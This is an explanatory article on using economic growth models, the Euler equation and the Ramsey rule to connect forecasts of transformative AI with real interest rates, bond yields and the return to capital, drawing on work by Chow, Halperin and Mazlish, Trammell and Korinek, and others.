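# Economic growth models for forecasting the effects of transformative AI on interest rates and returns

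## Real interest rates, consumption and transformative AI: the basic ideas

Growth models describe how much an economy produces and how much of that people consume or save. Most also yield an interest rate, because interest is what people receive for saving. Economists have recently used these models to study what would happen to interest rates, and to the returns on shares and other assets, if artificial intelligence made the whole economy grow many times faster than it does now. Some also work in the other direction, using the prices of government bonds to estimate what investors believe about AI. A 2023 essay by the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, which they later turned into an academic paper, does both. The models were developed from the experience of economies that grow by 2 or 3% a year, so a recurring question is how far to trust them when the change is large and sudden.

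### Bonds, yields and inflation

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. The borrower promises payments on set dates, and the bond's maturity is the time left until the last payment. Its yield is the average yearly return from buying it and holding it to maturity. An ordinary bond's payments are fixed, so its price falls when its yield rises. Suppose a bond pays $100 in ten years and nothing before then. A buyer who pays $82.03 for it earns 2% a year, since $82.03 growing at 2% a year for ten years comes to $100. If buyers start to demand 3%, they will pay only $74.41.

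The longer a bond's maturity, the more its price falls when rates rise. The same rise from 2% to 3% lowers the price of the ten-year bond by about 9%, but lowers the price of a bond that pays its $100 in thirty years by about 25%. Most government bonds also pay regular interest, the coupon, which returns part of the money early and so reduces the loss. *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), an article on the German investors' site AktienCheck, gives the example of a 30-year bond with a coupon and a yield of 5.37%, the yield on 30-year US government bonds at the start of December 2026. If that yield rose by one percentage point, the bond would lose roughly 13% of its price.

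Someone who lends $100 for a year at 5% gets $105 back, but if prices rise by 3% over that year, the $105 buys only what $101.94 bought at the start. The 5% is the nominal interest rate. The real interest rate is the return after inflation, here just under 2%. Subtracting inflation from the nominal rate gives a close enough estimate for most purposes. Growth models use real rates because savers care about what their money will buy.

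A ten-year lender's real return depends on inflation over the next ten years, which nobody knows in advance. A common shortcut is to use past inflation instead. Another AktienCheck article, also headed *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), took the ten-year US yield of about 4.9% on 30 November and subtracted the 3.3% rise in core prices (prices without food and energy) over the previous year to get a real yield of about 1.6%. The article calls this a rough calculation because it uses inflation over the past twelve months, while the investor's return depends on inflation over the next ten years.

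Inflation-linked bonds, which in the US are called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), avoid the guesswork. The Treasury raises the amount it owes in line with the consumer price index and pays the coupon on the raised amount. If prices rise by 3%, a $1,000 bond becomes a $1,030 bond, and a 2.375% coupon on it goes from $23.75 to $24.46 a year. Whatever inflation does, the holder's purchasing power grows at roughly the yield at which they bought, so that yield is a real rate that anyone can look up. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that on 19 November the Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at an auction of that maturity since July 2002. That is 1.3 points above the rough estimate for eleven days later. Most of the difference arises because breakeven inflation, the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields, was 2.15% at the auction,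 well under the 3.3% inflation of the past year.

Chow and colleagues use inflation-linked bonds because they consider statistical estimates of expected inflation so poor that most research using them has taught little about real rates. They acknowledge that TIPS yields are imperfect measures of real rates. For instance, investors may want a slightly higher yield for holding a bond that is harder to sell, and this extra yield has nothing to do with growth.

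The Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026) reports current yields every working day. The Treasury fits a curve to the yields of bonds on the market and reads off the ten- and thirty-year points, even if no bond has exactly that long left to run. On 4 August 2026 the real yield was 2.40% for ten years and 2.96% for thirty, against nominal yields of 4.63% and 5.18%. The ten-year real yield had risen to 2.903% by the auction of 19 November. The nominal 30-year yield was 5.37% on 1 December, so the 30-year real yield was probably above its August level too. The forecasts in later sections use a real yield of roughly 3% at both maturities as their reference point.

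These yields are high by recent standards. The 30-year real yield averaged 1.82% in 2010, 0.56% in 2012 and about 1% in the middle of that decade, according to *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), a FRED series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. As recently as March 2022 it was below zero. The rise during 2026 also comes mostly from real rates. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) compares ordinary ten-year yields with TIPS yields from late February onwards and finds that the TIPS yields account for most of the rise.

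### Why people who expect to be richer save less

A trainee pilot lives on $40,000 a year and has signed a contract that will pay her $120,000 a year starting next year. An extra $1,000 would let her repair her car today, but she would hardly notice it next year. Economists call the value of one more unit of consumption its marginal utility, and they assume that it falls as consumption rises. Saving would move the pilot's money into a year when each dollar matters much less to her, so she stops saving and may well borrow. Her choice reflects consumption smoothing, the wish to spread consumption evenly over time.

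Suppose that a dollar is worth a third as much to her when she spends three times as much. To save a dollar now, she would need to get three dollars back next year, which is an interest rate of 200%. Someone whose value for an extra dollar fell less as spending rose would accept a lower rate.

One pilot who expects a pay rise does not move the interest rate, because she can borrow from somebody whose pay is flat. If everybody expects a big rise at once, hardly anyone wants to lend, and the economy as a whole cannot consume goods it has not yet produced. The interest rate therefore climbs until people are content to consume what is available today. In the Mercatus Center's podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (31 March 2026), Halperin compares savings to apples, whose price goes up when the supply falls.

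Halperin adds that borrowing can also raise interest rates. Companies that expect high profits from AI borrow heavily to build data centres, and Halperin thinks this is probably raising rates already. This effect depends on the return on capital rather than on how much savers expect to consume, so it can raise yields even if no saver has considered AI.

People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, and no reason to save for a future they do not expect to live to see. Chow and colleagues therefore argue that expecting AI to enrich everyone or to kill everyone would push real interest rates up. If people expect a disaster that they will survive, they save more to prepare for it, which economists call precautionary saving, and this lowers rates.

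### What counts as transformative AI

The term comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Roughly, transformative AI is AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed version, which any one of three kinds of system would meet:

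- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition
- AI that could do, at about the cost of human workers, the jobs that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time employment or more than half of its wages
- AI-based technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that is itself the main driver of such a transition

The definition is based on effects, so a system could qualify without matching people at everything. It also leaves a lot to judgment. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser wrote that most people who encountered the short version misunderstood it, unless they already knew the foundation's work.

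Interest-rate models need a growth rate to represent transformative AI, and the usual one comes from an analogy with the industrial revolution. World output grew by something like 0.1% a year before 1700 and 1% a year after 1850, about a tenfold acceleration. Ten times today's 2 to 3% is 20 to 30%, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that drives world output to grow at about that pace. Her colleague Tom Davidson used the upper figure in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), which defines "explosive growth" as growth of 30% a year, against an average of about 3% since 1900. At 3% the world economy doubles in 20 to 30 years, and at 30% it doubles in two to three. After ten years, the economy would be about a third larger at 3% and nearly fourteen times as large at 30%. In Davidson's illustration, the electrification of Britain and the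 United States, which ran from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years under explosive growth.

The analogy is weak support for such an exact number. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, objected that ratios of growth rates are misleading. Going from 0.1% to 1% and going from 3% to 30% are both tenfold increases, but the first adds less than one percentage point of growth a year and the second adds 27. Economists also disagree about whether growth of this kind is coming. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a range of views, from the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% in total to US output over ten years, to forecasts of world growth above 30% a year.

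Other writers do without the benchmark. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked contributors to a 2025 conference to start from a capability, "a country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They left the effects on growth for each contributor to work out. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an "extreme" scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and US output grows by 15% a year. That is half the usual benchmark, but the paper still describes the effects as transformative. The 30% figure is best taken as a round number for growth far outside anything on record. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) still uses it, in a scenario where world growth goes from 2.07% in 2026 to 15%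 in 2027 and 30% from 2028.

### From growth to rates, and from rates to beliefs

One of the two uses of these models is forward forecasting, in which someone picks a growth scenario and works out the interest rates and returns that would go with it. In an example from Chow and colleagues, if everyone knows for certain that growth will rise from 2% to 30%, the real interest rate rises from 3% to 31% under common assumptions about savers. The growth scenario and the interest rate often come from different sources. Korinek and colleagues trace paths for output, wages and unemployment, but they do not model saving decisions or disruption in financial markets. Anyone who wants a bond yield to go with 15% growth therefore has to add a theory of saving.

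A backward inference starts from the bond yield and works out what investors must believe for that yield to make sense. Chow and colleagues argued from the low yields of 2022 that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years, an argument covered in a later section. Backward inference requires more of the model than a forward forecast does. A forecast can assume a path for growth and hold everything else fixed, but an actual market yield reflects everything else as well.

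The rise in yields in 2026 may have several causes. Yardeni Research, an investment research firm, thinks that strong demand for capital and scarce savings are pushing up the neutral rate, the real interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. According to Asianet Newsable, the firm attributes this to spending on data centres and chips, retiring baby boomers, tighter immigration policy and large federal deficits. If the firm is even partly right, hopes of explosive growth don't explain the whole rise.

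The answers matter to anyone who borrows or lends for a long time. A 30-year bond loses 13% of its value if its yield rises by one percentage point, and the forward forecasts involve changes of many points. Ten-year yields guide the rates on mortgages and company loans. Governments also pay more on new borrowing when yields rise. The US Treasury first sold its newest ten-year TIPS in July 2026 at a yield of 2.438%. When it sold another $19 billion of them in November, the yield was 2.903%, which added nearly $90 million a year in real terms to the cost of that borrowing. The backward use gives people who forecast AI a second opinion from investors with money at stake. Chow and colleagues regard it as the best outside evidence on timing, though they want it to be one model among several.

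Both uses rely on assumptions that suit gradual change. They assume that growth is steady or varies only a little around its average, that shocks are small, and that tastes stay the same, as do institutions such as taxes, property rights and a government's readiness to pay its debts. Later sections test these assumptions one at a time. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that growth of 10% or more would certainly show up in interest rates, while growth of 5%, already astounding for the United States, would be hard to detect in them. So if the method works at all, it works best for the scenarios furthest from experience. Chow and colleagues concede that the linear relation between rates and growth in past data may not hold for a change as large as transformative AI. The real rate never exceeds 5% in those data, which go back to 1985 for Britain and cover a shorter period for the United States,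 Canada and Australia, so a forecast of 31% rests on theory alone.

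## Turning a growth forecast into a real interest rate

The 31% forecast comes from a rule that relates the real interest rate to consumption growth. The rule follows from the choice between consuming a unit today and saving it.

### The saver's choice

A saver consumes c₀ this year and will consume c₁ next year. She can give up one unit now, put it into a riskless bond and get back 1 + r units in a year. Let u(c) be the utility (roughly, the satisfaction) she gets from a year's consumption of c, and u′(c) her marginal utility. Giving up the unit lowers her utility this year by u′(c₀), and each of the 1 + r units she gets back adds u′(c₁) to her utility next year. People also tend to prefer enjoying things sooner, so the model multiplies next year's utility by a discount factor β, slightly below 1.

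While the gain from saving exceeds the cost, she saves more. This raises the value of a unit this year, when she has less, and lowers it next year. She stops when

u′(c₀) = β (1 + r) u′(c₁).

Economists call this the Euler equation, after the mathematician Leonhard Euler, who worked out conditions of this kind for finding the best path through time. If she does not know c₁ in advance, she uses the average of u′(c₁) over all the futures she thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. With E for that average, the equation becomes

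u′(c₀) = β (1 + r) E[u′(c₁)].

The factor 1 + r stays outside the average because a riskless bond pays the same amount in every future.

Cochrane's finance textbook chapter *Consumption-Based Model and Overview* turns the equation into a formula for prices. It defines the stochastic discount factor as m = β u′(c₁)/u′(c₀). A bond that pays one unit next year costs E[m] today, so the riskless rate r satisfies 1 + r = 1/E[m]. The factor m is low in futures where people are rich, because an extra unit matters little to them, and high in futures where they are poor. Anything that lowers the average of m lowers the bond's price and so raises the riskless rate.

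To get numbers out of this, the model needs a formula for marginal utility. The usual choice is power utility, in which u′(c) = c^(−γ). With γ = 1, a person who consumes twice as much values an extra unit half as much, and with γ = 2 a quarter as much. If consumption is certain to grow at the rate g, the Euler equation becomes

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ,

where ρ is the rate of time preference, equal to 1/β − 1. For small rates this is very nearly

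r = ρ + γg,

which is the Ramsey rule. The first term is the interest people would demand from pure impatience if their consumption never changed. The second is the interest they demand for moving consumption from a poorer year to a richer one: growth sets how much richer, and γ sets how much that matters to them. The trainee pilot's 200% is the exact formula with γ = 1, ρ = 0 and consumption that triples.

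At ordinary growth rates, the exact formula and the rule give almost the same interest rate. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the exact rate is 3.02% and the rule gives 3%. At 30% growth, the exact rate is 31.3% and the rule gives 31%, but with γ = 2 the exact rate is 70.7% and the rule gives 61%. The rule is exact only if r, ρ and g are all continuously compounded rates, so forecasters of explosive growth should state whether theirs are.

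### Ramsey, Lucas and Breeden

*A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928) asks how much of its income a nation should save. On the optimal path, marginal utility falls each year at the interest rate r, or at r − ρ if people discount future utility at rate ρ. With power utility, marginal utility falls at the rate γg when consumption grows at g. Setting r − ρ equal to γg gives the rule r = ρ + γg again. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and introduced ρ only in the second part of the paper.

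He also assumed that no new inventions would appear except those that follow from accumulating capital, which is an awkward premise for a theory of AI. He noted that future inventions will make income easier to earn, which is a reason to save less now, but will also create new wants, which people can satisfy better if they have saved. The rule includes only the first effect.

Half a century later, Lucas (1978), in *Asset Prices in an Exchange Economy*, added markets and uncertainty. In his economy, identical consumers own shares in productive units. Output varies at random and nobody can store or influence it, so people consume all of it and only asset prices adjust. Each share price must then satisfy what he calls "a stochastic Euler equation", which is the equation above with an average over possible outcomes. Breeden (1979), in *An Intertemporal Asset Pricing Model with Stochastic Consumption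 and Investment Opportunities*, allowed for many goods and for investment opportunities that change over time. He found that an asset's risk depends on how its return moves with the whole economy's real consumption rather than with the stock market, a result that matters more for shares than for riskless bonds.

Ramsey and Lucas also use the same equation in opposite directions. In a simple version of Ramsey's economy, worked through in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), technology fixes the return on investment and consumption adapts. If the return is 5%, ρ is 3% and γ is 1, the best plan has consumption growing at 2%. In Lucas's economy, growth is given and the interest rate adapts. Turning a growth forecast into an interest rate follows Lucas's approach. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential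 risk, and asset pricing*, use it and explicitly assume, for simplicity, that the path of consumption does not adjust. In practice it probably would, because people could consume less and invest more for a while if AI made investment far more profitable.

The rule also applies only to long-term rates. When a central bank raises rates to fight inflation, growth slows, so over a year or two high real rates tend to go with low growth. Chow and colleagues attribute this to prices and wages adjusting slowly. Once they have adjusted, higher growth brings higher rates.

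### When growth is uncertain

Suppose everyone's consumption is equally likely to double or halve next year, so it rises 25% on average. With γ = 1, an extra unit will be worth half as much as today if consumption doubles and twice as much if it halves, an average of 1.25 times today's value. People therefore value an extra unit next year more than one now, even though they expect to be richer, because halving consumption raises the value of an extra unit more than doubling lowers it. With ρ at 1%, they would lend a dollar today even if they got back only 81 cents next year.

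Uncertainty about how good things will be does not have this effect. If growth next year is equally likely to be 2% or 30%, the same method gives an interest rate of 15.5%, a little below the 17% that the Ramsey rule gives for the average of the two growth rates, but far above the 3% for growth that is certain to be 2%. Chow and colleagues state more generally that news always raises the real rate if it raises consumption in some futures and lowers it in none. News that makes some futures better and others worse can move the rate either way.

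A formula for the general case needs an assumption about how the possible outcomes spread out. The standard one is that growth is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of c₁/c₀ follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. Call its mean g and its variance V. The derivation, which Cochrane sets out, takes three steps:

1. Under power utility, the ratio u′(c₁)/u′(c₀) equals e^(−γx), where x is the logarithm of c₁/c₀.
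2. If a quantity z follows a normal distribution, the average of e^z is e raised to the mean of z plus half its variance. Here z is −γx, with mean −γg and variance γ²V, so the average ratio is e^(−γg + γ²V/2).
3. Putting this into the Euler equation and taking logarithms gives r = ρ + γg − ½γ²V.

The last term measures precautionary saving. It grows with the square of γ, so the more people care about smoothing their consumption, the more uncertainty makes them want to save.

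The precautionary term is tiny for ordinary fluctuations in growth. If growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the variance is 0.0004, and with γ = 2 the term lowers the interest rate by 0.08 percentage points. Uncertainty about the long-run growth rate matters much more, because a mistaken view of it compounds every year, while good and bad years partly cancel out. If people's beliefs about the long-run rate have a standard deviation of s, the precautionary term in the yield of a T-year bond is ½γ²Ts², which is thirty times as large for a 30-year bond as for a one-year bond. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, derive a formula with the same feature and use it to separate news about growth from news about uncertainty.

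If ρ is 1%, γ is 2 and everyone is sure of 2% annual growth for thirty years, the 30-year real yield is 5%. If people then become convinced that AI will matter a great deal but don't know how, their central forecast might rise to 5% growth a year, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The growth term would rise from 4% to 10%, but the precautionary term would subtract 7.35 points, so the yield would fall to 3.65% even though the growth forecast had more than doubled.

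This result is sensitive to the choice of γ. With γ = 1, the same change in beliefs raises the yield from 3% to about 4.2%. The fall at γ = 2 also depends heavily on the worst outcomes. The bell curve in the example gives about a one-in-thirteen chance that consumption shrinks on average over thirty years, which is when a safe bond is worth the most. A forecaster who thinks that AI might disappoint but won't make people poorer should give the term much less weight than the formula does.

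The growth rate g is the mean of logarithmic growth, not the growth of average consumption, which is higher by half the variance. In the example of doubling or halving, average consumption rises by 25%, but the mean of logarithmic growth is zero.

### Why feared extinction raises rates too

Suppose that there is a yearly probability d that humanity dies out. The saver's bond is then worth something to her next year only if she is there to collect, which has a probability of 1 − d. Her Euler equation becomes

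u′(c₀) = β (1 − d)(1 + r) E[u′(c₁)].

(The equation that Chow and colleagues print has the same form, but it works only if the symbol they call the probability of death means the probability of survival.) The factor 1 − d does the same job as β, so for small probabilities d simply adds to impatience:

r = ρ + d + γg − ½γ²V.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that the happiness of later generations counts as much as ours, except that their existence is less certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, because of this exception, the yearly chance of extinction acts as a discount rate when summing expected wellbeing. Even someone who rejects impatience, as Ramsey did, therefore has a reason to discount a future that may not arrive.

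Fast growth and extinction risk therefore both raise rates because they lower the average value of a unit delivered next year. With γ = 1, certain growth of 30% cuts that value to about 77% of what it would otherwise be, because people will be 1.3 times as rich. A 23% chance that nobody will be alive also cuts it to 77%. In either case, a one-year riskless bond would pay about 31%.

Andrews and Farboodi model a random date after which assets no longer matter to anyone, either because of an existential disaster or because society has become so rich that another dollar makes no difference. Both outcomes affect bond prices identically, so a high yield alone does not show whether investors are very hopeful or very afraid.

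Beliefs about extinction risk have a smaller effect on interest rates than beliefs about explosive growth. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers cited by Chow and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. If people spread a 10% risk of extinction evenly over the next thirty years, d would be about 0.35% a year, and the 30-year yield would rise by about the same amount. Even a 50% risk over thirty years would add only 2.3 percentage points. Ordinary changes in bond markets could completely hide the smaller increase, but they could not hide the effect of explosive growth that everyone expected.

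### The 31% benchmark and a yield curve

Chow and colleagues got the 31% from what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, with ρ = 1% and γ = 1. With the same values, growth of 1% per person gives a real rate of 2%, which they thought was not far from the level in advanced economies when they wrote. At 30% growth, nearly all of the rate comes from the growth term, so the result depends heavily on γ. They regard values of γ from 0.5 to 5 as usual, which at 30% growth give rates from 16% to 151%.

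These are rates for a single year in which growth is already 30%. A bond bought today covers the years before the acceleration as well. Suppose everyone knows that transformative AI will arrive in exactly ten years, with growth of 2% until then and 30% afterwards. The one-year real rate will be 3% in each of the first ten years and 31% in each year after that. When nobody is in any doubt about future rates, lending for thirty years must earn the same as lending for one year thirty times over, since otherwise everyone would choose the better deal. The 30-year yield is therefore the average of the yearly rates: ten years at 3% and twenty at 31% add up to 650%, and dividing by thirty gives about 21.7%. (With exact yearly compounding it is 21.1%.)

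The same calculation gives the yield at any other maturity. The yield is 3% at maturities up to ten years, 12.3% at fifteen years and 17% at twenty years. For any maturity of T years above ten, it is 31% minus 280/T percentage points, so it rises steeply just after ten years and then levels off towards 31%.

In this example, the yield on a ten-year bond would not move on the day people learned when AI would arrive, because the bond matures before growth speeds up. Five years later, half of a new ten-year bond's term would come after AI arrived, and its yield would be 17%. Someone who wants to know whether investors expect transformative AI in the 2040s has to look at bonds that mature in the 2040s or later.

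Economists look at the later years separately by using forward rates, the yearly returns that today's yields imply for future periods. The real yields of August 2026, 2.40% for ten years and 2.96% for thirty, imply an average of roughly 3.2% a year for the twenty years from 2036. In the known-arrival example, the corresponding figure is 31%.

Bondholders would suffer very large losses. A bond that pays $1,000 in thirty years costs a little over $400 when yields are 3%, but its price would fall to a few dollars on the day of the news.

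The 21.7% applies to a zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment at the end. In this scenario, a coupon bond would get most of its value from the coupons paid in the first ten years, before growth takes off. A new 30-year coupon bond would sell at face value with a coupon of only about 9%. The US Treasury's published 30-year yields are for coupon bonds, so the forecast implies a published yield of about 9%, not 21.7%. Andrews and Farboodi work with zero-coupon yields, to which the formulas apply directly.

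Nobody will know the arrival date in advance, of course, and averaging yearly rates no longer works when the date is uncertain.

### What the derivation assumed

- **One representative consumer.** A single person, standing for everyone, does the saving, and g is the growth of that person's consumption. If people can insure against every risk, Andrews and Farboodi show, even quite different people add up to a consumer of this kind. Where they cannot, g should describe whoever actually prices the bonds.
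- **Time-separable power utility.** What people enjoy this year does not depend on what they consumed last year or on what their neighbours consume. They consume one kind of good, and γ never changes. It also does three jobs at once, as Cochrane points out: it sets how much people dislike uneven consumption over time, how much they dislike risk, and how much they save as a precaution.
- **Lognormal growth.** Only the precautionary term needs this assumption. The Euler equation holds for any distribution, and other distributions can give a very different term, especially if they make disasters more likely.
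- **A riskless bond.** The bond pays the same real amount in every future in which anyone is alive to collect. Inflation-linked government bonds come close, but a government can default, and the price index may track the cost of living badly in an economy full of new products.
- **A fixed consumption path.** Growth determines the interest rate, and the interest rate does not change growth.
- **Independent risks.** Adding d to the other terms assumes that extinction is equally likely whether growth is fast or slow. Andrews and Farboodi make a similar assumption and doubt it, since more effective AI would probably bring the end date closer. If extinction were likelier in the fast-growing futures, the survivors would more often be people in slow-growing ones, who value an extra unit more, and the real rate would be lower than the sum of the terms.

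## Choosing a growth path and a return to capital

The 31% forecast assumed growth of 30% a year. Forecasters usually get growth rates from models of production or from surveys of experts. Production models also give the return to capital, which is what an extra machine, building or computer earns after depreciation. Nobody would lend at 3% if they could safely earn 20% by buying a machine, so the return to capital is a second way to estimate the interest rate.

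### What an extra machine earns

Suppose a firm borrows $100 for a year at the real rate r and buys a machine. The marginal product of capital, MPK, is what the machine adds to the year's output, as a share of its price. The machine also wears out or becomes obsolete, losing a fraction δ of its value over the year. The firm comes out ahead if MPK − δ is greater than r, and in that case it buys another machine. If the number of workers stays the same, each new machine adds less than the one before, so firms stop buying when

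r = MPK − δ.

In the Cobb-Douglas production function, which most textbooks use, MPK equals capital's share of income times output divided by the capital stock. The default settings of *GATE* (2025), a growth model from the research group Epoch AI, put world output at about $110 trillion, the capital stock at $450 trillion, capital's share at 35% and depreciation at 6.5%. MPK is then 8.6%, and subtracting depreciation leaves a return to capital of 2.1%, which is not far from actual real yields. The match is partly luck, since a capital share of 40% would give 3.3%. Capital also normally has to earn more than inflation-linked government bonds because owning a machine is riskier, and a race for wealth among savers could widen the gap.

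In a consistent forecast, the return savers require, ρ + γg, equals the net return on firms' capital, MPK − δ. If a forecast combines 30% growth with a 10% return on capital, savers with ρ = 1% and γ = 1 would require a 31% return, so they would not save nearly enough to finance that growth.

### Growth with bottlenecks

AI speeds up growth least in models where some work always needs people. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe one such model, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Production takes many tasks, some of which only people can do. The tasks are complements, so having more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. In an illustration from *GATE*, if the supply of labour became infinite in a third of all tasks and stayed the same in the rest, output would increase only 2.25-fold.

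Growth then depends on how fast machines take over the tasks that still need people. When machines take over half of these tasks, people can do twice as much of each one that remains. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is below 1 when tasks are complements. If it is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output per worker grows by 2% a year. Automation of this kind may have driven much of the growth since the industrial revolution, and AI could continue it without growth accelerating.

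Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate this case as "business as usual" and get output growth of about 2% a year. They also simulate the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform every task people can. Whether AGI takes 20 years or five to arrive, growth settles at 18% a year and wages collapse. In another scenario, AI quickly automates most tasks but leaves a long tail of tasks it cannot do. Wages collapse here too, but start growing again after about nine years, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce.

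### When machines can do all the work

If machines can do every task, a growing stock of machines never runs short of workers. Output becomes proportional to capital, Y = AK, where A is output per unit of capital. Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. An extra machine adds A however many machines there already are, so the return to capital is A − δ and does not fall as capital accumulates. As in Ramsey's economy, technology sets the interest rate and the Ramsey rule gives the growth rate:

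g = (A − δ − ρ)/γ.

If A is 40% a year and depreciation is 10%, the real interest rate is 30%. With ρ at 5% and γ at 1.5, consumption grows by (30 − 5)/1.5, or 16.7%, a year. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, it grows by 29%.

When the return to capital is the starting point, the choice of γ changes the growth rate and leaves the interest rate at 30%, whereas it changed the interest rate when growth was the starting point. Starting from the return to capital is better for anyone who has a better idea of what automated factories could earn than of people's preferences.

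The example also casts doubt on the convenient values ρ = 1% and γ = 1. For capital to grow by 29% a year and replace the 10% that wears out, people must invest 39% of the capital stock every year. Output is only 40% of the capital stock, so they would be investing 97.5% of it. With ρ = 5% and γ = 1.5, they would invest about 67% of output, still far more than the roughly 27% that the world saves now.

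A net return of 30% would also require better machines than today's. On GATE's figures, annual output is about 24 cents per dollar of capital. If machines could do all the work at that ratio, capital would earn about 18% after depreciation. Korinek and Suh assume a 40% return, which gives 18% growth when ρ is 4% and γ is 2. With the same ρ and γ, 2% growth would imply an interest rate of 8%, well above any recent real yield. Korinek and Suh chose their starting point to match labour's share of income, so their model is more useful for comparing scenarios than for forecasting the level of rates.

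### Infinite growth and what might prevent it

Technology would probably keep improving after full automation, so A would rise. If A rose 2% a year from 40%, the interest rate would go from 30% to nearly 39% in ten years. Trammell and Korinek call this double-exponential growth, because the growth rate grows exponentially.

Output can even become infinite at a finite date, which economists call hyperbolic growth. This happens when machines do the research as well as the production. More output pays for more machines, which produce more ideas, which raise the output of every machine. Under power utility, a bond that pays out after that date is worth nothing today and has no finite yield. No physical economy can produce infinite output, so the date is best treated as the point after which the model gives no usable interest rate.

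Automating research while production still needs people has a less certain effect, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that a 10% increase in research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 3%. Growth would sustain itself only if the same increase raised technology by at least 10%. At 3%, automating research would lift long-run growth per person from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, a tiny change when population barely grows. In semiconductors, a 10% increase in research effort may raise technology by about 50%, and if AI research depended mainly on chips, growth could explode. Even at 3%, growth could speed up temporarily. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers,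 roughly the number of human researchers.

Land, minerals and energy could also hold growth back. Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that earns 10% of income, and they hold the general level of technology constant. As capital accumulates, growth eventually stops and the interest rate falls back to ρ, which is 4% in their calibration. Trammell and Korinek instead let technology improve, so long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the income share of the inputs that people cannot accumulate. Before full automation, those inputs are mainly labour, with a share of about 67%. Afterwards, they are only natural resources, with a share of about 5%. If technology improves by 1% a year, full automation therefore raises long-run growth from about 1.5% to 20% a year. A forecaster who thinks that resources will prevent explosive growth has to argue either that technology will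 stall or that resources will take a much larger share of income than they do now.

GATE combines many of these mechanisms in one simulation. Each year an imaginary planner divides output among consumption, computer chips, AI research and ordinary capital. More computing power automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power, so the economy gradually approaches the Y = AK case. Epoch AI reports that the large gains take about a decade to arrive. The model avoids infinite growth by keeping all technology outside AI fixed. Its developers write that letting AI speed up research in general would often produce hyperbolic growth, which their solution method cannot easily handle.

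The amount of investment the planner chooses is a reason to be cautious about the results. Potlogea and Ho put GATE's optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, more than a fifth of world output, and compare it with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners have committed to their Stargate data centres. Epoch AI itself considers some of the predictions unrealistic. Part of the reason is the assumption that AI software can replace workers in every task without robots or other equipment. GATE also has no markets, so it cannot show what interest rate would persuade people to give up enough consumption to fund this investment.

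### What economists and forecasters expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast US growth twice, first without assuming any particular rate of AI progress and then assuming rapid progress by 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can work in any home or factory. The table shows median forecasts of yearly GDP growth, averaged over the five years before 2030 or 2050. The last column shows each group's average probability that growth will exceed 10% around 2050 if progress is rapid.

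| Group | Expected, 2030 | Expected, 2050 | Rapid AI, 2030 | Rapid AI, 2050 | Chance of growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 7.4% |

The rapid scenario is close to Korinek and Suh's AGI, yet the median economist expects growth of 3.5% in it, not 18%. The economists mostly attributed this to slow adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. The survey's scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, so AI could advance rapidly in the laboratory while the economy changes slowly. Karger and colleagues found that the forecasters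 disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would arrive.

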